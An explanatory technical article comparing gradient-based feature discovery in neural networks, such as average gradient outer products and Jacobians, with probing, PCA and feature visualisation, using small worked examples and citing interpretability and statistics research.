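# Gradient-based discovery of what a neural network has learned without labels, compared with probing and feature visualisation

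## What it means for a network to have learned a structure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs fit a body of data. Engineers choose the training procedure, but not which properties of the input the trained network will depend on. For example, a classifier that tells huskies from wolves might rely on the shape of the snout or on the snow in the background. Gradient-based feature discovery is a group of methods for identifying these properties. The analyst differentiates the network's output with respect to its inputs, internal values or weights, collects the derivatives over many examples, and extracts the directions that dominate them. Two established alternatives are probing, which trains a small model on labelled examples to predict a property from the network's internal values, and feature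 visualisation, which synthesises an input that strongly activates a chosen part of the network.

### Activations and directions

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the result on. The list of numbers at a layer for a given input is called the activation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes, in an appendix, a network small enough to check by eye. It takes three whole numbers i, j and k, computes a hidden layer holding i + j, i + j + k and k, and outputs the middle value. The input (3, 4, 2) gives the activation (7, 9, 2) and the output 9.

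A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. Multiplying an activation by a direction entry by entry and adding the results gives the activation's value along that direction. The activation above has the value 9 along (0, 1, 0) and 5.8 along (0.6, 0, 0.8). A neuron is a single entry of the activation, so it corresponds to a direction along an axis, and in many layers the axes are no more special than any other direction. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying any invertible linear transformation to such a space, and undoing it in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different neurons. The axes do matter where a ReLU acts on each entry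 separately, but even there features need not line up with them.

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and represents, often as a direction. In the toy network, i + j is a feature. The term is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and tentatively used the last. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the stricter condition that a feature's activation must both predict the concept and causally affect its expression. They also treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation, since researchers have found representations that no single direction captures.

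### Gradients, the Jacobian and principal components

A gradient lists how fast one output changes as each of several numbers changes. In the toy network, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation is (0, 1, 0), because only the middle entry affects the output. The gradient with respect to the input is (1, 1, 1). These gradients are the same for every input because the network is linear. In general, gradients depend on the input. For example, the gradient of x² is 2 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 10.

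The Jacobian does the same for many outputs at once, with one row for each. From the toy network's input to its hidden layer, the rows are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Its singular vectors are perpendicular input directions, each with a matching output direction, ranked by how much the matrix stretches them. The most stretched input direction here is about (0.63, 0.63, 0.46), which becomes 2.2 times as long. The least stretched is (0.71, −0.71, 0), which shrinks to zero, so raising i by one and lowering j by one leaves the hidden layer unchanged. The network has discarded the difference between i and j, and the Jacobian shows this without anyone having to look for it.

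In a deep network, the Jacobian gives only the first-order effect of a change, which is accurate when the change is small. It also varies from one input to the next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* justifies averaging it across prompts on the grounds that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to express a concept with how the concept is used in that prompt.

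Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, then the most variable direction perpendicular to that, and so on. It uses no gradients. If i, j and k vary independently and by equal amounts, the first principal component of the toy network's hidden layer is about (0.58, 0.79, 0.21), and it accounts for 79% of the variance.

### More features than dimensions

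A space of n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A network can store more than n features if their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues called superposition. This overlap causes interference, so a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of the others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either present or absent, share a single number, which equals the first minus the second. A value of 1 means that only the first is present, −1 only the second, and 0 neither. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently, both are present on one input in ten thousand, and a readout with a ReLU recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the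 features are, so a linear probe can score badly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

Training can produce such arrangements by itself. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise in other ways.

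PCA and singular value decomposition return perpendicular directions, at most one per dimension. In the pentagon example, they can at best identify the plane that contains the five features, but not the individual features.

### Present, varying and used

"What a network has learned" can mean what information an activation contains, what varies most in it, or what the later computation uses. Probes address the first, PCA the second and gradients the third, and the results can differ completely.

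In the toy network, the first entry of the hidden layer is i + j, so a probe for i + j would score 100%. But the output does not depend on that entry. Changing it from 7 to 100 leaves the output at 9. The first and third entries always add up to the total i + j + k, so a probe for the total could read that sum, which also has no effect on the output. PCA does no better here, because its first component mixes the one entry that affects the output with two that do not. The gradient is (0, 1, 0), which correctly shows that only the second entry affects the output.

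Real models show the same gap between the information they contain and the information they use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in trials where a language model picked the wrong answer, a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream recovered the correct one with 73.9% accuracy, about 37 times chance. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues tested the link between presence and use more directly. They repeatedly fitted a probe for a property, projected its direction out of the activations, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a property's probing accuracy does not correlate with its importance to the task.

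Variance can also mislead about what a network has learned. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It generalised perfectly on both and used the same kind of linear classification for each in its last step. In the layer just before that step, the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%. The top principal components separated the inputs clearly by the linear property but showed almost nothing of the nonlinear one, so an analyst who treated variance as a measure of importance would have missed half of what the network does. The order of learning explains part of this gap, which narrowed when the network was trained on the nonlinear property first.

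The opposite mistake is to credit the network with structure that belongs to the data. An Apollo Research post, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Suppose every input pair (x, y) happens to lie on some complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. PCA or any similar method can still find the curve in the activations. The post's other example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x². The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, but nothing in the activations marks that direction as special. A commenter who tried the example found two dominant principal components in the activations, and noted that PCA on the gradients instead gives the direction the output depends on.

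*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the leading directions of a suitable average of gradients over a dataset are those in which perturbing the data changes the output most. A gradient is also the limit of a very small intervention, so it carries causal information that a probe's accuracy does not.

A gradient is limited evidence of whether a network uses a structure, because it measures sensitivity only to small changes at one point. A ReLU that is switched off has a gradient of zero even if a larger change to its input would switch it on. A gradient can also measure sensitivity to a change that the data never produce. In the toy network, for example, no possible input changes the middle entry alone. Barez and colleagues review evidence that gradient-based saliency maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output,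 can highlight inputs to which the model is insensitive, and that different attribution methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction.

A subtler limit is that a single importance score doesn't show how the network computed the quantity being scored. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives a second toy network, which adds four numbers using two partial sums, one of the first two inputs and one of the last two. For the inputs 3, 4, 5 and 2, both partial sums equal 7. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, assigns each of them the value 7, even though they come from different inputs. The Jacobian between the layers has different rows for the two sums, so it keeps that information.

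In activation maximisation, the main technique of feature visualisation, the analyst picks a unit, holds the weights fixed, and adjusts the input until the unit responds as strongly as possible. This also uses gradients, but to find one extreme input. With inputs from 0 to 9, the first hidden unit of the toy network responds most strongly when i = 9 and j = 9, whatever the value of k. This correctly describes the unit, but the unit has no effect on the output. The analyst also has to choose which units to examine. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts over 5,000 channels in the convolutional layers of one image classifier, Inception V1.

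### What "without labels" covers

"Without labels" means that nobody gives the analysis a list of candidate properties, such as "the first number is even". Most of the networks in question were still trained on labelled data. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained a small network on pairs of integers, with their sum modulo 29 as the label. The analysis that followed used only the trained network and a set of inputs, which were grouped by the gradients of the weights.

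A probe needs labels. To probe for evenness, the analyst must label every training example as even or odd, and the result gives no information about properties that nobody labelled. Lists of labelled concepts take a lot of work to build and are still incomplete. Network Dissection, a method that matches units of image networks to human concepts, relied on 60,000 annotated images covering more than 1,000 concepts. *Learned Features* reports that 193 of the 512 channels in one layer of the classifier VGG matched none of them.

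The method still depends on human judgement in several places. The analyst chooses the data, and a direction that a language model uses only for French will not show up in gradients averaged over English text. The analyst must also choose which output to differentiate. The gradient of a classifier's "husky" score shows what matters for huskies, and a language model has a separate score for every token in its vocabulary. Lin had to decide whether to treat each output class separately or stack them all into one large matrix, and either choice is defensible.

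A direction is a list of numbers. To call it "past tense", somebody has to look at the examples that score high and low along it and decide what those at each end share. Some directions may have no name, and Barez and colleagues explicitly allow for concepts that are coherent and reusable inside a network but that people have no word for.

Researchers often use labels to evaluate directions that were found without them. Lin compared the directions found in a pretrained language model with an automatically generated set of grammatical features. These annotations played no part in finding the directions, so the discovery itself was still label-free, but the score reflects only the features in that set.

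### Why known structure is needed

All of these methods produce output whatever network they are given. PCA returns principal components for an untrained network, and the Jacobian of a network with random weights has singular vectors. A reader looking through the top-scoring examples for each direction will often find a theme. The Apollo post warns that directions a network computes as by-products and never uses can still appear related to a particular task, and so look "very interesting and interpretable".

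Tests on trained networks have confirmed this worry. Sparse autoencoders are a popular label-free method that describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a direction reflects structure the network has learned.

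Intervening on the network is a better test, but not a conclusive one. In steering, for example, researchers add a direction to the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacing the part of an activation that lies in some subspace can change behaviour exactly as intended and still give a misleading picture of how the model produces that behaviour.

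Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish four claims: that a feature is readable, that its direction is correctly identified, that altering it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and that the whole account predicts cases it was not fitted to. Each needs its own evidence. Identification is the hardest to check in an ordinary network, because there is no known correct direction to compare with. A method's error can be measured when somebody has established the answer independently, either by solving the function by hand or by working out the algorithm of a small trained network, as others had done for modular addition before Lin's tests.

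The drawback is that such networks are tiny. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models, and it is just as unclear whether a good score on a solved problem would carry over.

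## Worked examples on functions small enough to solve by hand

When a function has a short formula, we can see which variables it uses and work out what a method should return. Four such functions show how PCA, probes, gradients and activation maximisation reach different results. Each function can stand for a trained network, and its variables for the network's inputs or the entries of an activation. We calculate the averages exactly, as if we had unlimited data.

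### One relevant variable

Let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁², where all three inputs have mean zero. x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, while x₃ is independent of both and has variance 100. Only x₁ affects f, so the correct direction is (1, 0, 0).

PCA's first component is x₃, which accounts for 100 of the 102 units of variance. The next is the sum direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), with variance 1.9, and the last is the difference direction (0.71, −0.71, 0), with variance 0.1. None of them is x₁. PCA would give the same three directions for any other function of these inputs, because it doesn't use f. *Learning Gradients* (Wu, Guinney and colleagues, 2010) gives a curved version of this example. Its data lie on a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, and the output depends only on the position along the roll. The data vary most across the width of the sheet, which doesn't affect the output.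 Averaged gradient products recovered the two dimensions that contain the roll.

The best linear probe for x₂ has weights (0, 1, 0) and makes no errors, although f ignores x₂. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a probe uses and what a trained model uses, after splitting the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Removing the features that a probe shared with the model flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

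A probe can also miss something the function computes. If the inputs are symmetric about zero, x₁² has no correlation with any of them, so the best linear probe for x₁² always predicts the same constant. Barez and colleagues warn that low accuracy may mean only that the probe is not expressive enough, as it does here.

The gradient of f is (2x₁, 0, 0). It equals (6, 0, 0) at x₁ = 3 and (−6, 0, 0) at x₁ = −3, and it averages to zero over the whole dataset. An analyst who looked only at the mean gradient would wrongly conclude that f depends on none of its inputs.

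Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging prevents the cancellation. This outer product is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the gradient's entries i and j. Here its only nonzero entry is 4x₁², which is 36 at both x₁ = 3 and x₁ = −3 and averages to 4 over the input distribution. The averaged matrix is called the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) computes it at each layer of trained networks.

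The eigenvectors of the AGOP give the directions. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) shows that each eigenvalue of the AGOP is the mean squared slope of f along its eigenvector, and is zero exactly when f is constant along that direction. In the example, (1, 0, 0) has eigenvalue 4 and every direction perpendicular to it has eigenvalue 0. The correlation of 0.9 and the variance of 100 don't affect the answer.

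The mean gradient is sometimes informative. The AGOP equals the outer product of the mean gradient plus the covariance of the gradients around that mean. If x₁ had mean 3 instead of 0, the mean gradient would be (6, 0, 0) and the AGOP entry would be 40, with 36 from the mean and 4 from the spread. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) state in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* that, for a function of a single direction, the mean gradient finds that direction unless the average slope along it is zero. With zero-mean inputs, it therefore misses x₁² but finds x₁³, whose average slope is 3. The AGOP detects both functions. Averaging second derivatives detects x₁², for which the average is 2, but misses x₁³, because its second derivative, 6x₁, averages to zero.

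The same distinction applies to networks with several outputs. Suppose a network outputs both x₁² and x₂. Its Jacobian has the rows (2x₁, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first row averages to zero, so the averaged Jacobian shows no dependence on x₁. For several outputs, Radhakrishnan and colleagues multiply the Jacobian's transpose by the Jacobian. The average of that product has 4, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it does show the dependence on x₁. However, it no longer shows which output each direction affects, or whether it raises or lowers that output. An averaged Jacobian keeps this information, which a readout such as the Jacobian lens uses to turn activations into words.

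Activation maximisation needs a limit on the size of the input, because x₁² can grow without bound. Among inputs of length one, the maxima are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Gradient ascent reaches one or the other depending on the starting sign of x₁, so a single run finds only one of the two maxima.

The result also depends on the kind of limit the analyst sets. If the analyst instead limits how unusual the input may be, judged by the covariance of the data, the maximum is at (1, 0.9, 0) or its negative, because an input with x₁ = 1 typically has x₂ near 0.9. This input looks more natural, but it gives a nonzero value to x₂, which f ignores.

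### A product of two variables

Let f = x₁x₂, where both variables have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation r. The gradient is (x₂, x₁). Its outer product with itself has x₂² and x₁² on the diagonal and x₁x₂ off it. Averaging over the data gives the AGOP, whose rows are (1, r) and (r, 1). Inputs that f ignores would add only rows and columns of zeros.

At r = 0 the matrix is the identity, which stretches every direction in the plane equally. The AGOP correctly shows that f depends only on the plane of x₁ and x₂, but any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally good eigenvectors, so the pair a computer returns is arbitrary.

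Some functions have no preferred axes. Constantine and Diaz mention the sum of squares x₁² + x₂² + …, which rotation leaves unchanged. The product x₁x₂ does have preferred axes, since it stays at zero along either coordinate axis and rises or falls fastest along the diagonals. The AGOP loses this shape because it keeps only the average squared slope in each direction.

At r = 0.9 the eigenvalues are no longer tied. The eigenvectors are now the sum direction (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 1.9, and the difference direction (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 0.1. Only the data have changed, not f, but an analyst might report that the network has one important feature, x₁ + x₂, and one minor feature, x₁ − x₂. At r = −0.9 the difference would appear to be the important feature instead. The AGOP in this example is identical to the covariance matrix of the inputs, so within the plane it gives the same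 directions as PCA.

Neither pair of axes is wrong. Write s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Then

x₁x₂ = (s² − d²)/2.

The product x₁x₂ can also be written as half the difference of two squares, (s² − d²)/2, where s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, s² is 32 and d² is 2, so half the difference is 15, which equals 3 × 5. A network could compute the function either way, and nobody could tell which from its outputs.

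Activation maximisation and probing don't settle whether the features are x₁ and x₂ or s and d. With inputs restricted to length one, activation maximisation returns plus or minus the sum direction for every value of r, because x₁x₂ is largest when x₁ and x₂ are equal. Probes would recover x₁, x₂, s and d perfectly. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" seem like two features, while cat + car and cat − car seem like mixtures of features. In the case of the product x₁x₂, the function alone isn't enough to support this intuition.

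A sum direction in an AGOP could also reflect how the network represents its inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features are correlated and a small network has room for only one, it stores (a + b)/√2 and drops the difference. The AGOP alone can't show whether a sum direction comes from the network's representation or just from the correlation in the data.

Independent component analysis is a well-understood statistical way to fix the axes, but it requires an extra assumption. It looks for axes along which the data are statistically independent. Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the method fails for normally distributed variables because rotating independent normal variables of equal variance produces another such set, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. With suitable non-normal variables, the axes can be recovered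 up to their order, scale and sign. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, each 1 or −1. Then s and d are dependent, since exactly one of them is always zero, and only the original axes give independent variables. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) extends the result to a class of nonlinear mixtures, where geometry determines everything except one rotation, and assuming that at most one variable is normal removes that ambiguity. The axes found this way are axes of the data, and the network may not use the same ones.

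The subspace is therefore much easier to recover than the axes within it, and much of the theory guarantees only the subspace. Wu and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the relevant directions, but this doesn't determine how the eigenvectors are oriented within that span. Yuan and colleagues measure error only after rotating the estimate to best fit the true basis. By that measure the estimate at r = 0.9 has zero error, and its subspace overlap with the plane of x₁ and x₂ is 2, the maximum, even though each estimated direction is 45 degrees from both x₁ and x₂.

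Recovering the subspace can take fewer examples than learning the function. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) study polynomials of d inputs, each input equal to 1 or −1, that depend on only a few directions in the input space. They fit a predictor by kernel regression, a standard non-neural method, and compute its AGOP. Predicting a cubic accurately takes on the order of d³ examples. If the cubic's terms of degree two or less already involve every relevant direction, slightly more than d² examples are enough to find the subspace, provided that other conditions hold, including that the directions are spread over many inputs. At d = 100, ignoring constant factors, finding the subspace takes somewhat over ten thousand examples, compared with roughly a million for accurate prediction.

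The diagonal of the AGOP gives the mean squared slope for each original variable, so an analyst interested in those variables can read it without choosing axes. For the product, both diagonal entries are 1 for any r.

### Three features in a plane

The plane in the product example had enough dimensions for both variables, but in superposition there are more features than dimensions. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues found that this equilateral triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. By their measure, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension.

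Suppose exactly one of the three features is present at a time, each equally often, and the network computes one output per feature by applying a ReLU to the activation's value along that feature's direction. When the first feature is present, the values along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The network recovers all three features without error.

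The rows of the Jacobian from the activation to the three values before the ReLU are the three feature directions. To find its singular vectors on the activation side, we add up the outer product of each row with itself. The first row's outer product has 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The other two each have 0.25 in the top left and 0.75 in the bottom right, and their off-diagonal entries, −0.43 and 0.43, cancel. The sum is 1.5 times the identity, so both singular values are √1.5, or about 1.22, and any two perpendicular directions can be the singular vectors.

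Turning the whole triangle by 20 degrees would give the same matrix. Infinitely many arrangements produce this sum, so no procedure that starts from it can recover the features. PCA has the same problem, because the covariance of the activations is 0.5 times the identity. The problem also arises with five features in a pentagon, whose outer products sum to 2.5 times the identity.

If some features are present more often than others, the tie is broken, but the eigenvectors still don't all match features. When the first feature is present half of the time and the others a quarter each, the AGOP after the ReLU has the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the first is a feature. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, even the leading eigenvector is about 10 degrees off.

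When only one feature is present, the individual gradient still gives that feature's direction. For the first feature, the other two ReLUs are off, and the gradient of the summed outputs is exactly (1, 0). Across the dataset the gradients take three values, one for each feature, so grouping them before averaging would recover the triangle. This depends on sparsity, because when the first two features are present together, both of their ReLUs are on and the gradient is the sum of their directions, which points directly away from the third.

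A probe for any one feature finds that feature's direction, as does activation maximisation on the matching output. Both methods succeed because the analyst has already chosen which feature or output to look at.

### A saturated sigmoid

The sigmoid smoothly maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a slope parameter of 20, it is f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−20x)). To eight decimal places, the output is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so x completely determines the output. But the gradient at x = 1 is 20 f(1 − f), or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The function has saturated, meaning that it has flattened out and a small change in x barely changes the output.

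Taking outer products does not help here, because the gradients do not cancel. Detection depends on whether any of the data fall on the slope. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared gradient is 1.67 and the AGOP detects x easily. Nearly all of that value comes from the 30% of inputs between −0.3 and 0.3. If x is only ever 1 or −1, the mean squared gradient is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

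This can reverse a ranking of variables by importance. For example, the output could be f(x) + 0.001y, where x is always 1 or −1 and y is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Switching x changes the output by 1, while moving y across its whole range changes it by 0.002. The AGOP's diagonal entries are 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for x and 10⁻⁶ for y, so y appears to matter hundreds of millions of times more. PCA happens to put x first, because x varies more than y.

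Steeper switches also make the mean squared gradient harder to estimate from a sample. With a slope parameter of 2,000 and x spread evenly, the exact value rises to 167, but only about 0.3% of inputs contribute noticeably to it. A sample of 100 examples would include none of those inputs about three times in four.

Researchers who explain individual predictions have known about saturation for years. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient on the flat part is zero, so it gives x no credit for the rise. The paper requires that a variable get some credit if changing it alone changes the prediction, and calls this requirement sensitivity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a milder case, 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and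 x = 1 but has a gradient of 0.034 at x = 1.

Integrated gradients fixes these cases because the gradients along its path add up to the full change in the output, but the result depends on the baseline. For the sigmoid at x = 1, a baseline of −1 gives x a credit of 1, a baseline of 0 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 0.5 gives about 0.00005, because the path from 0.5 to 1 stays in the flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that common baselines can fail in this way in language models too.

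When the sigmoid is the last step, a simpler remedy is to differentiate its input, 20x, whose gradient is 20 everywhere. This does not help with saturation deeper inside the network.

Redundancy can also reduce a gradient to zero. In a transformer, attention computes a score for each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values stored at those positions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with the values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Lowering either of the first two scores moves weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1 and the gradient for each score is zero. Removing both scores at once shifts the weight to the third position, and the output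 falls to 0. Edin and colleagues report that this problem occurs across all the inputs and language models they tested. Their correction computes the gradient as if the weights were spread more evenly, so that positions with different values contribute and the gradient's terms no longer cancel.

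## Averaging gradient outer products over the data

For a function with a short formula, we can calculate the average gradient outer product exactly. A trained network has no such formula, so the analyst estimates the average from a sample of inputs:

1. Choose a layer, and treat the rest of the network as a function of the activation at that layer. Choose one number that this function returns, such as a classifier's score for "husky".
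2. Run n examples through the network. For each one, backpropagate from the chosen output to the chosen layer. This gives a gradient g with d entries, one for each entry of the activation.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the results: AGOP = (g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ)/n.
4. Compute the eigenvectors, sort them by eigenvalue, and keep those that come before a sharp drop.

In a wide layer, it is easier to stack the gradients as the rows of an n × d matrix. The right singular vectors of this matrix are the eigenvectors of the AGOP, and its squared singular values divided by n are the eigenvalues.

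### Choices that change the answer

Researchers usually differentiate a logit, the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities, because probabilities saturate. Differentiating the loss instead changes how much each example counts. With squared error, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by a number proportional to the error, so each example's outer product is weighted in proportion to its squared error. A network that fits its training data perfectly therefore has a loss AGOP of zero on that data, even though it has learned a great deal. This makes the output AGOP the natural choice for studying a trained network.

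For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian is the sum of the outputs' separate gradient outer products. Outputs with large gradients dominate this sum, and computing a separate AGOP for each output avoids that. In a classifier, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it makes sense to subtract the mean logit before taking gradients. A language model has too many outputs to differentiate one by one. Instead, one can multiply each output by a random sign, add the results and backpropagate once per example, which on average gives the same matrix as the full sum.

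The sample also has to be large enough. With one output, n examples can produce at most n nonzero eigenvalues. An analyst who uses 200 examples in a layer of 1,024 units will see the eigenvalues drop to zero after the 200th or earlier, whatever the network has learned. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that, for a quadratic predictor with normally distributed inputs, the estimate settles once the number of fresh examples is much larger than d.

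Subtracting the mean gradient before taking outer products removes any purely linear dependence, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Centring therefore helps isolate nonlinear effects but is risky as a default.

Multiplying the output by a constant does not change the AGOP's eigenvectors, but rescaling one input does. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its gradient entry by 100 and its diagonal entry in the AGOP by 10,000. Standardising the inputs removes this dependence on units, so the AGOP measures the effect of a typical change in each input rather than a one-unit change.

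### Origins in statistics and engineering

Zhu and colleagues trace the method to statistical work on dimension reduction. In 1989 Härdle and Stoker, and separately Powell, Stock and Stoker, published estimators that averaged the gradient, and later estimators averaged its outer products. These statisticians had only noisy measurements of an unknown function, so they had to estimate its gradients before averaging them.

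Engineers later used the same matrix to study computer simulations with many parameters. They call the space spanned by the matrix's leading eigenvectors the active subspace, a term used in the title of Constantine's 2015 book on the method. Engineers can explore a simulation with far fewer runs if it depends mainly on two combinations of its 50 parameters.

An analyst of neural networks is in a similar position to the engineer, because the function is available and backpropagation gives its exact gradients.

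### Multi-index models

A multi-index model is a function of many inputs that depends on only a few weighted sums of them. It has the form f(x) = h(Ux), where U has r perpendicular rows of length one and r is much smaller than the number of inputs d. Statisticians call the span of these rows the central subspace. Researchers test methods on these models because they choose U themselves and can score each method's result against it.

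By the chain rule, the gradient of f at any input x is Uᵀ∇h(Ux), a linear combination of the rows of U. All the gradients therefore lie in the central subspace, as do the eigenvectors of the AGOP with nonzero eigenvalues.

Deciding how many eigenvectors to keep can still be difficult. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, use a function that arranges five inputs in a ring and multiplies each by its neighbour:

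x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁.

If the inputs are independent and normal with variance 1, the AGOP has 2 on the diagonal for these five inputs, 1 for pairs two steps apart on the ring, and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 4, 2.62, 2.62, 0.38 and 0.38, followed by zeros for any inputs that the function ignores. The largest drop comes after the third eigenvalue, so an analyst who kept only the directions before that drop would lose two of the five that the function depends on.

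The result of Zhu and colleagues for cubics is one case of a general theorem about recovering the central subspace with kernel regression. This method predicts a label from a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples, as measured by a function called the kernel. Besides uniformly random inputs of 1 and −1, the theorem assumes that:

- the target polynomial's degree and number of relevant directions stay fixed as d grows, and the noise in the labels is normally distributed;
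- the kernel is a suitably smooth function of the inner product of two inputs, as polynomial and exponential kernels are;
- the number of examples is d^(p+δ), where p is a whole number and δ lies between 0 and 1.

With this many examples, kernel regression learns only the part of the target of degree p or less. The top r eigenvectors of its AGOP still converge to the central subspace as d grows. As with cubics, this requires that the low-degree part involve every relevant direction and that the directions be spread over many inputs. In experiments with 100 inputs, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the prediction error was still relatively large. The researchers also tested directions that each involved only about four inputs, which violates the second condition, and concluded from their experiments that recovery works more widely than the theorem guarantees.

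The condition on the low-degree part matters. Dandi and colleagues proved that, for a purely quadratic target with normal inputs and clearly fewer than d² examples, almost none of the AGOP's total (the sum of its eigenvalues) lies in the central subspace. The fit contains about d²/2 coefficients, and the small errors in the irrelevant ones add up. The top few eigenvectors could still be correct, since the result concerns only the total. Their own method averages the outer product of each input with itself, weighted by the label, and keeps the leading eigenvectors, without fitting a predictor. It needs only somewhat more than d log d examples. At d = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 460 examples instead of 10,000.

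An AGOP can only reveal a dependence that the fitted function already has. This is a drawback for a statistician who wants to learn about the target, but it is desirable when studying what a particular network has learned.

### The neural feature ansatz

In 2022, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture that training encodes the AGOP in a network's weights. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the weight Gram matrix WᵀW determines how strongly the layer scales each input direction. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input entry. The ansatz is that, in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP computed at the layer's input. Later versions allow it to be proportional to a power of the AGOP, often the square root.

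Their best-known illustration compared two small networks that detected glasses in photographs of faces. They froze the first layer of one network at its random starting weights and trained all the layers of the other. Both networks fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained one made far fewer errors on new faces. The diagonal of its first-layer Gram matrix, displayed as an image, showed the outline of glasses.

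They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the AGOP and the Gram matrix of the weight changes was above 0.85. In four face-classification tasks, including detecting smiles and neckties, the first-layer correlations ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. The published version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, reports supporting evidence from convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer language models.

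Some of this correlation is automatic. By the chain rule, the gradient at the layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient at the layer's output before the nonlinearity. The AGOP therefore equals WᵀKW, where K is the AGOP at that output, so the same W appears in both matrices. Beaglehole and colleagues measured this effect in a network trained on the ring function. They found a similarity of 0.93 between the two matrices. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell only to 0.53, so a similarity of about one half was not evidence of learning in that network.

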